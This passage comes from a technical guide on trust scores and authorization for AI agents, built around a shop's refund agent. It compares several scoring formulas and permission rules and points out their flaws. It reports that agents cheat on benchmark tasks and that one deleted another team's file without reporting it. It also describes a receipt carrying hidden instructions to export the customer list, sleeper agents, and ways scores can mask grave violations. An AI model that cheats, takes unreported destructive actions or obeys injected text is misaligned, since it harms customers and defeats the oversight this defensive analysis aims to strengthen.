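| New model | Yes, unless the provider keeps the old name | Re-test, then discount |
| New tool | Yes | Keep the score for old tools, start a new one for the new tool |
| New instructions | Yes, even for a comma | Keep after a trivial edit, otherwise re-test |
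| New owner | No | Keep the log, verify the owner, reset if the policies differ |
| Copied agent | Yes, because the identifier is one of the fields | Discount |
| Long idle period | No | Re-test |

#### A new model

A model swap can change an agent's conduct more than almost anything else on the list. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report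 it.

If the shop moved its refund agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would change one line of the agent's definition, and the trust score would stay the same until new violations came in. KYA's risk score might not change either, because it adds between 0 and 10 points depending on which of four broad classes the model belongs to, and two Google models would probably be in the same class. The service might also miss worse conduct by the new model, since marking a refund as paid without paying it breaks neither the 14-day rule nor the $500 limit. If the shop swapped the models in the other direction, the new model would inherit the old one's poor record.

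The scenarios behind the 62.8% give the agent a chance to cheat, and many refunds may not, so the figure isn't a forecast for the refund agent. Gray Swan counters that agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate among the models discussed in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, and Grok's was 78%. Gray Swan (2026) also evaluates models privately for AI labs, but it pays for the public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Such figures are a reasonable basis for re-testing an agent, but not for calculating a correction to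 its score.

A re-test should use the shop's own agent with the new model in place. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, ran five models through the same nine tasks and scored the full record of each run. The averages ranged from 95.1 out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the five models also judged the runs, so the exact ranking is open to doubt, but the spread is large enough to show that an agent's score can depend heavily on its model.

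The shop could replay old refund requests, including the awkward ones, with the payment tool disconnected. To conclude with 95% confidence that the new version breaks a policy in at most 2.5% of cases, the shop would need to run 119 test cases that resemble real requests and find no violations.

#### New tools and instructions

If the shop gives the agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, the agent's 2,000 recorded actions are still good evidence about refunds, but they include no vouchers. With a separate score for the new tool, the agent doesn't lose trust it has already earned, and it isn't trusted to issue vouchers just because it handled refunds well. If the new tool runs code, a full re-test is safer, because the agent can use it to reach things its other tools couldn't.

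Edits to the instructions are harder to judge from the outside. The agent in *AgentPolicyForge* broke the policy far less often when its instructions included the policy, so deleting one paragraph could invalidate a good record. Mantas Mazeika, who works on CheatBench, told IT Brew that adding lines such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. KYA can show that the instructions changed, but a person has to read the edit and decide whether it matters. Quadri adds 10 risk points to an agent that has 20 or more versions in 30 days, which seems sensible because no version lasts long enough to build much of a record.

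#### New owners, copies and idle agents

When an agent changes hands, its behaviour may stay the same while the rules it must follow change. Violations are always judged against a particular policy, so if the shop sells its refund agent to a company that allows only seven days and $200, a clean record under the old limits is little evidence that the agent will follow the new ones. The buyer could check the old log against its own policies, but the agent was never told to follow them, so the result would probably be too harsh. The new owner also has to pass its own identity check. Hood's draft doesn't yet specify what happens to an agent's verified status when its owner loses control of the web domain that supported it.

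A copy starts with the same definition as the original, so the original's record is relevant evidence. The copy still needs its own identifier, because the two will serve different customers and may store different memories. KYA includes the identifier in the fingerprint, so even an exact copy gets a new hash, and KYA relies on an optional link to the parent to recognise it as a copy. When the parent's risk score rises, KYA uses this link to add 8 points to the score of a direct copy, 4 to a copy of that copy and 2 to the next generation. The shrinking amounts make sense if each owner edits the agent. If nobody does, a flaw in one of its tools is as serious in the third generation of copies as in the first.

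An idle agent is the easiest to overlook because its definition hasn't changed, even though the refund rules, the tools and the model behind the name may have. Some formulas lower an agent's score while it is idle. This doesn't show whether the agent still works properly, but a short re-test does. KYA also lets an operator set an expiry date on an agent's approval and adds 20 risk points once the date has passed.

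### Who pays when one agent delegates to another

Suppose the refund agent sends photographs of receipts to a document-checking agent. One receipt contains hidden text that instructs the reader to export the customer list, and the document checker tries to call an export tool it has no permission to use. The refund agent's own calls break no rules. If a score counts only an agent's own calls, the agent can keep a perfect record while its helpers misbehave. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe each handover of this kind as a potential accountability gap.

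KYA holds the refund agent responsible for its helper in two ways. Before anything goes wrong, it raises the refund agent's risk score for relying on a risky helper. In Quadri's example, a bank's triage agent gets 8 extra points for delegating to a high-risk agent, which raises its score from 53 to 61 and moves it from medium to high risk. KYA adds at most 25 points, and only after it has observed the helper at work, so that a helper doesn't count as risky merely for being new.

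KYA also lowers the refund agent's trust score each time the document checker misbehaves. It tags the checker's forbidden call with the refund agent's identifier and takes 3 points off the refund agent's score of 50. After four such calls the score is 38, below the 40 at which KYA rates an agent "risky". After twelve it is 14, below the 15 at which the rating becomes "blocked". A data leak takes off 10 points, so starting from 50, two leaks make the refund agent "risky" and four make it "blocked".

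Quadri tested this on a simulated attack in which compromised helpers passed harmful content up to a clean coordinating agent. Without the two mechanisms, the coordinator triggered no warnings. With them, KYA assigned responsibility to the coordinator from the first malicious call. In a further set of cases, it identified the right agent every time. Quadri built these cases, so the results show that the mechanism works as intended but don't measure how often it would identify the right agent in real use.

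The paper is inconsistent about whether KYA also lowers the document checker's score. In one passage, KYA lowers only the score of the agent that delegated the task, but in a worked example it lowers both. Lowering both seems better, because the shop's other agents will go on relying on the document checker if its score doesn't drop.

A helper's violations should arguably count against the refund agent, which passed on the customer's file and will act on the answer. Otherwise an operator could route every risky step through disposable helpers. But the refund agent may not have chosen its helper, because a developer set up the connection. Twelve forbidden calls by a faulty document checker would then stop all refunds, even though replacing the checker would fix the problem. Even after the replacement, the refund agent's score would still reflect the old checker's violations.

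An operator can handle this by logging each handover separately and recording which agent asked, the task and the access passed on. The shop can then lower the refund agent's score at once as a precaution and restore the points if the log shows the helper was entirely at fault. The log also helps with a weakness in the fingerprint. The refund agent's definition lists the agents it may delegate to, but if the document checker gets a new model, only the checker's own fingerprint changes.

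### Retiring an agent

To retire an agent, the shop first has to revoke its credentials, including its key to the payment system, and those of any helpers it created, which may keep running after the agent has stopped. This is much easier if the agent never had lasting access. Kurtz and Krawiecka favour granting each right for a single task and withdrawing it automatically when the task ends, which leaves few forgotten credentials to find.

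Relying parties also need to know when an agent has retired. Hood recommends that they treat a score of 0.00 like "410 Gone", the response a web server gives for a page that no longer exists. But 0.00 also marks an agent as untrustworthy, so an agent that leaves with a clean record needs a separate "retired" status. Relying parties may also learn of the retirement late, because they can keep using the last signed score until it is too old. The draft's recommended limits run from 30 seconds for payments to 24 hours for read-only requests. If the shop forgot to revoke a credential, the retired agent might still be able to look up data for most of a day.

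The shop should keep the record after the agent is retired, because a customer may dispute a refund months later. KYA enforces minimum retention periods: one year for the payment card industry's security standard, six years for the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), and seven or ten years for the EU's AI Act (Quadri's paper gives both figures). Operators should check these figures before relying on them, because the GDPR sets no general six-year minimum and bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The shop could delete customers' details early and keep the record of the agent's decisions.

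Nobody should reuse a retired agent's identifier. KYA stores scores by identifier, so a new agent that took over the identifier could also take over the old agent's score, along with any permissions that outsiders had attached to it. A registry can prevent this by keeping a permanent list of retired identifiers and refusing to reissue them. Customers can still see the same name in the chat window, but the new agent's entry should link to the old one so that the shop can't discard a bad record by registering the agent again.

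## Computing the score and updating it after each action

Once the log belongs to one registered agent, the governance service needs an update rule, a formula that computes a new trust score from the agent's record and its latest action. Most published rules take one of four approaches: averaging violations over the whole record, using a moving average that gives recent events more weight, modelling counts of good and bad actions with a Beta distribution, or letting the score rise slowly and fall sharply.

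These scoring rules can produce very different scores for the same agent. Suppose the refund agent takes 100 clean actions and then tries to send the customer list to an outside address. The service blocks the attempt and records one violation of a coercive rule, with a severity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent loses between 1% and 30% of its score, depending on the scoring rule.

### Averaging violations over the whole record

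Gaurav and colleagues call the GaaS score the Trust Factor (TF) and print two formulas for it. The results below use the one in their appendix, because their recommended weights belong to it:

TF = 1 − (αV<sub>coer</sub> + βV<sub>norm</sub> + γV<sub>mim</sub> + δS) / (N + ε)

N is the number of actions the agent has taken. The three V terms count its violations of coercive, normative and mimetic rules, and α, β and γ are their weights. S is a running total of severity, δ is its weight, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The running total is

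S = Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sup>N−k</sup>s<sub>k</sub>

where s<sub>k</sub> is the severity of action number k (zero if the action was clean). The decay factor λ lies between 0 and 1, so older violations count for less. Gaurav and colleagues give no value for λ, but they do recommend weights for their two test settings.

| Weight | Essays | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| α (coercive) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| β (normative) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
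| γ (mimetic) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| δ (severity) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the trading weights, which suit an agent that handles money, the attempted leak adds 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 to the top of the fraction. N is now 101, so the score falls from 1 to 1 − 1.44/101 = 0.986. An agent whose first action was the same violation would score −0.44, although Gaurav and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1.

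The severity term is meant to keep an agent with a few grave offences from looking trustworthy, but dividing by N largely defeats that purpose. If every action has severity s, S levels off at s/(1 − λ), which is 9 when both s and λ are 0.9. N keeps growing, so the severity term shrinks towards zero.

If a writing agent breaks one coercive rule with every action, V<sub>coer</sub> equals N, the severity term shrinks towards zero, and under the essay weights the score rises towards 1 − α = 0.4. With the same values of s and λ, the score is 0.04 after the first violation, 0.17 after ten and 0.36 after a hundred, so the agent seems to improve even though every action breaks the rule. Gaurav and colleagues suggest sending high-risk cases to a human when the score is below 0.3, but this agent's score would rise above that threshold with its 36th violation. Multiplying S by (1 − λ) instead of dividing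 it by N would keep the severity term on a fixed scale. The agent's score would then start at about 0.36 and fall towards 0.04 as the violations continued.

The formula in the main text is

TF = α(1 − V<sub>norm</sub>/N) + β(1 − V<sub>coer</sub>/N) + γ(1 − V<sub>mim</sub>/N) − δS

Here α applies to normative violations and β to coercive ones, the reverse of the appendix. The swap can change which violation lowers trust more. Under the appendix formula with the essay weights, hate speech (coercive, severity 0.9) adds 0.96 to the penalty, while a phrase that fakes compliance (normative, severity 0.7) adds 1.08, so a writing agent loses more trust for faking compliance. With the two weights swapped, hate speech adds 1.16 and faking compliance adds 0.88.

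The main-text formula also doesn't divide S by N, which matters even more. With the trading weights, a clean record scores 1.5 and the attempted leak lowers it to 0.956, a loss of 36% instead of 1.4%. If λ is 0.9, most of that loss disappears within about 20 clean actions.

It isn't clear which formula the experiments used. Essay-writing agents had average trust scores as high as 2.275 in one simulation, but the appendix formula can't exceed 1, and the main-text formula can't exceed 1.7 with the essay weights. Anyone who builds on GaaS should choose a formula, write down the weights and test the formula on a few invented histories before using real ones.

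### Moving averages

Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* describes RewardService, a scoring component with five parts. Each part has a score from 0 to 100 and a fixed weight in the total.

| Part | Weight | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Policy checks and successful tasks |
| Security posture | 0.25 | Events inside or outside the agent's permitted boundary |
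| Output quality | 0.20 | Successful and failed tasks |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Use of the token and computing budgets |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Connections with other agents |

Each event sends a signal x to one or more parts, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. The part's score q then becomes

q′ = 0.9q + 0.1 × 100x

The 0.1 is the smoothing factor, the share of the new score that comes from the latest signal. The total score is ten times the weighted sum of the five parts, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

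If all five parts start at 100, the attempted leak lowers security posture from 100 to 90. This reduces the total by 10 × 0.25 × 10 = 25 points, from 1,000 to 975. If the developer also records the event as a policy violation, the agent loses 50 points.

The refund agent may never reach 1,000. Each part of the score starts at 50, and a successful task raises only policy compliance and output quality. If the shop records only task results, 100 successes raise the agent's score to 725, and the attempted leak then lowers it to about 712.

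RewardService counts every successful task as evidence of compliance, so a refund that broke the 14-day rule would raise the policy score if no one noticed. A failed task lowers only output quality, which is reasonable because an agent can fail while obeying the rules.

The standard security signal is also binary. A developer can send an intermediate value, such as 0.5 for a minor breach, but no single security event can lower the score by more than 25 points, whether the agent tried to contact an unapproved website or to leak every customer's address.

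Under this rule, seven good signals to the same part of the score remove just over half of an offence's effect. The score changes with each signal rather than with time, so how long the effect lasts depends on which events the shop logs. If every tool call sends a security signal, the effect of the attempted leak might disappear from the score in an afternoon. If the shop records security events only when something goes wrong, the security part never recovers.

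### Counting in a Beta distribution

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, such as the chance that an agent's next action will be safe. It has two parameters, *a* for good evidence and *b* for bad, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Reputation systems for online markets have used Beta distributions since the early 2000s.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to teams of agents that may contain a sleeper, an agent that behaves well until a trigger makes it misbehave. A safe action raises *a* by ω, and an unsafe one raises *b* by ωΨ. The context factor ω is at least 1 and is larger for critical tasks, while the penalty factor Ψ makes unsafe actions count for more than safe ones. The trust score is the average, *a*/(*a* + *b*).

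Li and colleagues require Ψ to be much greater than 1 but don't give a value. Suppose it is 10, ω is 1, and the agent starts at Beta(1,1), which represents no real evidence and gives a score of 0.50. After 100 clean actions, the score is 101/102, or 0.990. The attempted leak adds 10 to *b*, and the score falls to 101/112, or 0.902. The agent needs 1,010 more clean actions to return to 0.990.

A new agent's starting trust score in DynaTrust is unclear. DynaTrust sets every agent's initial trust to 1.0, but the average of a Beta distribution is always below 1 because *b* must be greater than zero. It also lists 0.95 and 0.25 as tuned values of α and β, its names for *a* and *b*. If those are the starting counts, a new agent would begin at 0.79.

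When Ψ is 1, the score estimates how often the agent behaves safely. A larger Ψ pushes the score below that rate. With Ψ at 10, for example, an agent that breaks a rule once in forty actions would settle at about 0.80, although 97.5% of its actions are clean. The lower score may be a useful warning to a relying party, but it doesn't mean the agent has an 80% chance of complying.

The Beta method can show how much evidence supports a score, an advantage that DynaTrust does not use. With Ψ at 1, an agent with ten clean actions and no violations has an average of 0.92, but there is still a 5% chance that its true rate of safe actions is below 0.76. After 100 clean actions, this lower limit is 0.97. A service that published the limit would give new agents low scores because it knew little about them, and would not need a separate starting value.

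DynaTrust gets its evidence from other AI models. A fast model screens each instruction, and a jury of agents votes on the doubtful ones. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and stated confidence, so an agent with an undeservedly high score has extra influence over other agents' scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious jurors could defeat the check.

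In a 100-turn test, a coding agent mixed 20 attacks with ordinary work. Its score fell sharply when it attacked and partly recovered in between. The system removed the agent at turn 69, when its score fell to 0.226, below the limit of 0.3. The replacement started with a clean record and reached a score of about 0.95 within three turns, which is generous for an agent with the same role and capabilities as the one removed.

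Li and colleagues also compared DynaTrust with a strict version that isolated an agent after any single failed check. The strict version blocked slightly more attacks, 94.8% compared with 92.4%. But it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 2.2% for DynaTrust, and completed only 66.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.9%. Keeping a record of past checks seems useful when the checks make mistakes. An operator with a nearly error-free check for one grave offence has less reason to wait for a second offence before isolating the agent.

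### Slow gain and sharp loss

AgentCap, which Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, issues a short-lived permit for each tool call and keeps a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. It uses one formula for normal outcomes and another for anomalies:

Normal: *t*′ = *t* + *r*(1 − *t*)

Anomaly: *t*′ = *t*(1 − *d*)

By default, the gain rate *r* is 0.01, the loss rate *d* is 0.3, and an agent starts with a score of 0.8. A clean action raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1, while an anomaly lowers the score by 30% of its current value.

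After 100 clean actions, the refund agent's score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.927. The attempted leak multiplies this by 0.7, giving 0.649, and the agent then needs about 156 clean actions to return to 0.927. Three anomalies in a row lower a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The last score is low enough for AgentCap to revoke all the agent's permissions.

Suresh and Gao varied the settings one at a time across 23 configurations. AgentCap confined the agent after one to ten anomalies, depending mostly on the loss rate. It took three anomalies at every gain rate tested, from 0.005 to 0.05. That result is weak evidence about recovery, because the gain rate matters only when clean actions come between the anomalies. Every configuration allowed the legitimate request in its trial, but one request per trial is a weak test of whether the rule treats honest agents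 fairly.

A bigger problem is that AgentCap counts every denied request as an anomaly and lowers the score, whatever the reason for the denial. Its sample banking policy lets an agent send money only if the agent has first obtained permission to check the balance and has a score of at least 0.8.

Suppose a new agent mistakenly makes the two requests in the wrong order. AgentCap denies the payment and cuts the score to 0.56. The agent checks the balance and retries the payment, but its score is now too low, so AgentCap denies the payment again and cuts the score to 0.40. A third attempt lowers the score to 0.28, below the limit of 0.3, and AgentCap confines the agent, just as it would after three attacks.

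An operator can prevent this spiral by excluding denials that the score itself caused. The operator could also penalize a missing step less than an attempt to use forbidden data. AgentCap's formula has no severity term, so the second change would need a different loss rate for each type of violation.

### The same history under all four rules

The table compares the results. The GaaS results use the appendix formula, the trading weights and an assumed λ of 0.9, and the DynaTrust results use an assumed Ψ of 10.

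| Rule | Before the violation | After | Share of score lost | Clean actions to regain half the loss | Clean actions to regain all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaaS | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.4% | 29 | Never exactly |
| RewardService | 1,000 | 975 | 2.5% | 7 | 38, after rounding |
| DynaTrust | 0.990 | 0.902 | 8.9% | 92 | 1,010 |
| AgentCap | 0.927 | 0.649 | 30% | 51 | About 156 |

Much of the difference comes from the chosen numbers, not the type of formula. RewardService would react much more strongly with a smoothing factor of 0.5, and DynaTrust would react much less with a Ψ of 2. But the types of formula also differ in how they treat a long clean record, whatever numbers are chosen. The next table shows the score just after the violation for three lengths of record.

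| Clean actions before the violation | GaaS | RewardService | DynaTrust | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.869 | 805 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.986 | 975 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 975 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

In GaaS and DynaTrust, a violation lowers an agent's score less when the agent has a long clean record. After 1,000 small refunds, an attempt to leak the customer list barely changes the score. This is reasonable for minor slips, since one late refund in a thousand is a good result, but much less so for an act that a sound agent should never attempt. RewardService and AgentCap instead deduct about the same share of the score after 1,000 clean actions as after 100.

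The rules also disagree about steady, mildly imperfect conduct. An agent that commits the same severe violation once in every forty actions eventually averages about 0.98 under GaaS, 994 out of 1,000 under RewardService, 0.80 under DynaTrust and 0.57 under AgentCap. If *p* is the share of actions that are violations, the DynaTrust score tends to

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Ψ*p*)

and the long-run average of the AgentCap score is the same expression with *d*/*r* in place of Ψ. The default *d*/*r* is 30, so over a long period AgentCap is as strict as a Beta count that treats each violation as thirty clean actions.

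Readers therefore can't interpret a score of 0.80 without knowing the scoring rule and its settings. A payment company that accepts scores from several governance providers can't compare them directly, even if all the scores use a scale from 0 to 1.

### Combining the parts into one number

In a weighted sum, strong parts can hide a weak one. The refund agent in RewardService could breach its security boundary so often that its security part falls to zero. If the other four parts stay at 100, its total is 10 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0) = 750, which is still in Microsoft's "trusted" band of 700 to 899. If policy compliance also falls to zero, the total is 500, the same as a new agent's score.

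Microsoft's published Rust code takes a plain average of the parts that have received at least one signal, ignoring the weights. With security at zero and the other four parts at 100, the total is 800, which is also in the "trusted" band. The attempted leak in the worked history lowers the total by 20 points in this version instead of 25.

The plain average can also lower the total after good behavior if the part being updated has no history. Suppose the shop has recorded only policy compliance and output quality, and both are at 100, so the total is 1,000. The agent then has its first security event, in which it stays within its boundary. The code creates a security part at 50, raises it to 55 and includes it in the average, and the total drops by 150 points to 850.

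Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, requires every version of the software to follow one trust model, so these differences may disappear. Until they do, an operator should compare the code it runs with the documentation.

AgentAudit, from Nag and colleagues, grades a completed run rather than each action as it happens. Its total is a weighted sum of ten parts, each scored from 0 to 100. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with zero for security and full marks elsewhere would score 92. To prevent this, AgentAudit caps the total at 30 whenever security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is at 29.9 or below. Tool faithfulness measures whether the agent's answer matches what its tools returned, and execution integrity measures how far the run strayed from the expected steps.

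The cap prevents nine good marks from hiding one severe failure, but it also makes the total drop sharply just below the threshold. With full marks elsewhere, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while 29.9 gives 30. A small error by the model that judges the run could therefore change the total by about 64 points. Nag and colleagues describe the weights as defaults that still need empirical calibration.

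Even with the cap, an agent can fail completely in one area and still get a high total score. The security score is a weighted sum over six types of attack. If an agent fails completely against instructions hidden in documents, which have a weight of 15%, and resists the other five perfectly, its security score is 85. This is far above the level that triggers the cap, so its total can still reach 98.8. The cap also doesn't cover instruction integrity, which checks whether the user's request survived unaltered. Nag and colleagues give instruction integrity one of the two highest weights because a failure there invalidates every later stage, yet an agent that scores zero on it can still get a total of 85.

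The same averaging appears in scores for an agent's add-on skills. *Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores a scripted skill by averaging the results of checks on its advertised features. If a missing feature counts as zero, a skill that delivers 19 of its 20 features scores 0.95, even if the missing one is the step that asks for approval. For skills built on an AI model, the paper uses exp(−γΔ), where Δ is the gap between claimed and measured performance and γ is an adjustable constant. This formula penalises a large gap heavily, but Gaurav and colleagues had rejected exponential penalties for GaaS because they are hard to calibrate and can push a score to zero too soon.

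An operator could instead use the lowest part as the total, so that high scores elsewhere can't make up for a weak area. However, one noisy measurement would then determine the whole score. A weighted geometric mean, which raises each part to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, is a compromise. A security score of zero makes the total zero, but under RewardService's weights a security score of 50 still gives 841, compared with 875 for the weighted sum. The operator could also keep security out of the total and give it its own threshold, which is easier to explain.

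Microsoft partly follows this last approach. Alongside RewardService, it offers a monitor that suspends an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or ten denied requests. These triggers don't depend on the trust score, but they all require repeated events. A single severe action, such as an attempt to leak the customer list, would set off none of them, so it needs a separate trigger.

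### How long an offence counts

In the examples so far, the violation came last. If it comes first and 100 clean actions follow, the final scores are 0.991 under GaaS, 1,000 under RewardService, 0.90 under DynaTrust and 0.84 under AgentCap. The RewardService score no longer reflects the violation at all. DynaTrust gives the same score in either order because it adds up counts regardless of when each one arrived.

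Both results can be a problem. An agent that leaked data last week shouldn't look spotless because it has since answered 100 routine questions. But if the shop has fixed the fault that caused the leak, an old count is poor evidence about the repaired agent. A common remedy is to shrink both Beta counts slightly before each update. Multiplying them by 0.99 gives a memory of roughly 100 actions. With a Ψ of 10, an agent then needs about 230 clean actions to recover to 0.990 after one violation, instead of about 1,000.

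The other common method uses a fixed window. Microsoft's calibration guide gives a formula separate from RewardService, with four parts on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The compliance part has a weight of 0.35 and loses 50 points for each violation in the last 1,000 actions or seven days, whichever covers more. The attempted leak would lower the total by 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 points. If the service also classes it as an anomaly, the behaviour part loses 200 points at a weight of 0.25, which lowers the total by another 50.

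If each violation in the window carries a fixed penalty, a busy agent scores lower on compliance than a less active one with the same violation rate. Twenty violations bring the compliance part to zero, whether the agent took 1,000 actions in the window (a 2% violation rate) or 10,000 (0.2%). An operator could avoid this by basing the penalty on the violation rate, but then a long record can dilute a grave offence, as in GaaS.

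A window also keeps the full penalty for a violation in place until the violation leaves the window, then removes it all at once. The guide softens this by letting a score rebuild at 10 points a day after a violation and limiting any increase to 50 points a day. Because these limits are daily, an agent can't erase a violation in an hour by making thousands of harmless calls.

No single memory length suits both minor and serious violations, so an operator can give them different ones. For example, the penalty for a late refund might fade over a few hundred actions, while an attempted data leak stays on the record until a person has found the cause and closed the case. GaaS comes closest to separating the two by giving severity its own term, but its decay factor makes the most serious part of the penalty fade first.

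### Scores that fall while an agent is idle

An unused agent produces no new evidence, so some rules lower its score over time. Microsoft has published at least three versions of this rule, which produce very different scores. Suppose the refund agent has a perfect score of 1,000 on Friday at 8 p.m. and does nothing for 60 hours, until Monday at 8 a.m.

Under the calibration guide, the agent still has 1,000 points, because decay starts only after seven days. From then on it loses 2 points a day, so a month without work lowers its score by 46 points. A floor also limits the total loss, so an agent in the highest band can't fall below 700 through inactivity. This protects agents that are offline for planned maintenance.

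The network engine in Microsoft's monitoring tutorial subtracts 2 points an hour from the agent's score in the example settings, leaving it at 880. The engine restarts the timer whenever it records a positive signal.

Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, a Rust package, adds 10 points for each success, subtracts 50 for each failure and multiplies the score by 0.95 for every hour since the last update. After 60 hours without an update, the shop's best agent would have 46 points on Monday morning, a score typical of a compromised agent.

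The hourly multiplier also affects working agents. An agent that completes one successful action every hour gains 10 points and loses 5% of its score each hour, so its score settles at 200 even if it never makes a mistake. To stay at the starting score of 500, it needs a success about every 24 minutes. As a result, the score mostly measures how busy the agent is. A developer can turn the decay off by setting the multiplier to 1.

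Idle decay also combines conduct and inactivity in one number, so a score of 700 might belong to an agent with several recent violations or to one with a perfect record that has been idle for months. An operator could instead leave the score unchanged during idle periods and show the date of the last recorded action beside it, so that a relying party can distinguish inactivity from violations.

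## Turning the score into permissions

A trust score has no effect on an agent until the operator ties it to permissions. The simplest method is to set a separate threshold for each kind of action. Microsoft's calibration guide offers three sets of thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1,000: a conservative set for regulated industries, a moderate one for most companies, and a permissive one for internal tools and experiments.

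| Action | Conservative | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Write data | 600 | 500 | 300 |
| Send email | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Deploy software | 800 | 700 | 500 |
| Delegate to another organisation | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| Administer systems | 950 | 900 | 800 |

A newly registered agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600. Under the conservative thresholds, it can read and write data but not send email. Under the permissive ones, it can also send email and deploy software. The guide gives no violation rates for agents at any score, so an operator has to choose between the thresholds without knowing how much risk each carries. The list also omits payments. If the shop treats a refund as writing data, even the conservative thresholds let a new agent issue refunds.

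The thresholds conflict with the tiers in the same guide. Under the tier rules, an agent that drops below 300 can't perform any operations, but the moderate thresholds let it read data down to 200. The tier rules make agents between 300 and 499 read-only, but the permissive thresholds let them write data throughout that range and send email from 400. An operator who uses both needs a rule for conflicts, and applying the stricter limit is the safer default.

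Single thresholds also make small changes in the score matter too much. Under the conservative set, a new agent at exactly 600 loses write access after its first violation, which lowers its score by 17.5 points. It recovers 10 points a day, so it needs two days to regain access. An agent whose score stays near a threshold may gain and lose the same permission every few days. Microsoft requires seven days of observation before an agent moves up a tier, but 600 lies in the middle of a tier, so the wait doesn't apply. Requiring a higher score to regain a permission than to keep it would help.

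### Rules that no score should relax

GaaS, the design from Gaurav and colleagues, uses the score differently. The agent's trust decides how the service responds to a violation.

| Agent's trust | Coercive rule (hard limit) | Normative rule (conduct) | Mimetic rule (good practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Warn and lower the score | Allow with a notification | Reward or do nothing |
| Medium | Block and lower the score | Warn | Minor warning |
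| Low | Block | Block | Block |

Operators choose the two scores that separate the rows. The top left cell conflicts with the paper's main text, which makes no exception for trusted agents, and the exception could be harmful. Suppose the refund agent has 100 clean actions and then sends the customer list to an outside address eight times in a row. With the trading weights and a decay factor of 0.9, its score is still 0.905. If the shop set the high-trust threshold at 0.9, the decision table would let all eight leaks through with a warning. The table would also block an essay from a low-trust writing agent for lacking a conclusion.

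A little arithmetic shows where a score can reasonably decide. Suppose the score *s* really is the probability that an action obeys the rules, that skipping human review saves an amount B, and that a violation costs L. Skipping the review pays off on average only if

s > 1 − B/L

If a review takes $5 of a manager's time, the agent needs a score above 0.90 to pay a $50 refund without review and above 0.99 to pay a $500 one. For an action that could cause a $1 million leak, it needs a score above 0.999995, or fewer than one violation in 200,000 actions, which no agent can demonstrate with a record of a few thousand actions.

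Scores therefore suit frequent actions that do little harm and are easy to reverse. The service should block an action at every score if it would do great harm and no legitimate task requires it, as with exporting the customer list. Some costly actions, such as refunds above $500, are occasionally legitimate, and a manager can approve each one however good the agent's record is.

In AgentCap, Suresh and Gao suitably limit the score's role by making it one of seven conditions that a tool call has to meet, so a high score can't make up for failing any of the others. Their banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and the service also checks where the recipient's account details came from. It refuses the payment if they appear only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read. An approved agent gets a permit that covers one call and expires after 30 seconds.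 The 0.8 threshold leaves little room for error, since a new agent that causes one anomaly needs 79 clean actions before it can send money again.

### TRAP, a rule with six levels

A threshold table looks only at the current score. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule that also remembers the agent's current level of authority and how its condition has been changing. They call it the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). At each decision interval, it combines three signals, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

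g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

T is the agent's trust score, S is the stability of its operation, and R is the risk of its current situation. An agent with T = 0.8, S = 0.8 and R = 0.2 has a readiness of 0.60. Cutoffs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5, so this agent has level 3 authority.

TRAP then applies the first of these steps that fits:

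1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new readiness, unless it already holds a lower one.
2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top edge of the agent's current level, TRAP counts one good reading. After three in a row, the agent rises by one level and the count starts again.
3. Otherwise the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

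Suppose the refund agent is at level 3 and something goes wrong, cutting its readiness from 0.60 to 0.30 in one interval. The drop of 0.30 triggers the first step, and the agent falls straight to level 1. Even if readiness then returned to 0.60 immediately, the agent would need six intervals to climb back to level 3, three for each level.

The result is very different if the same decline takes five steps of 0.06.

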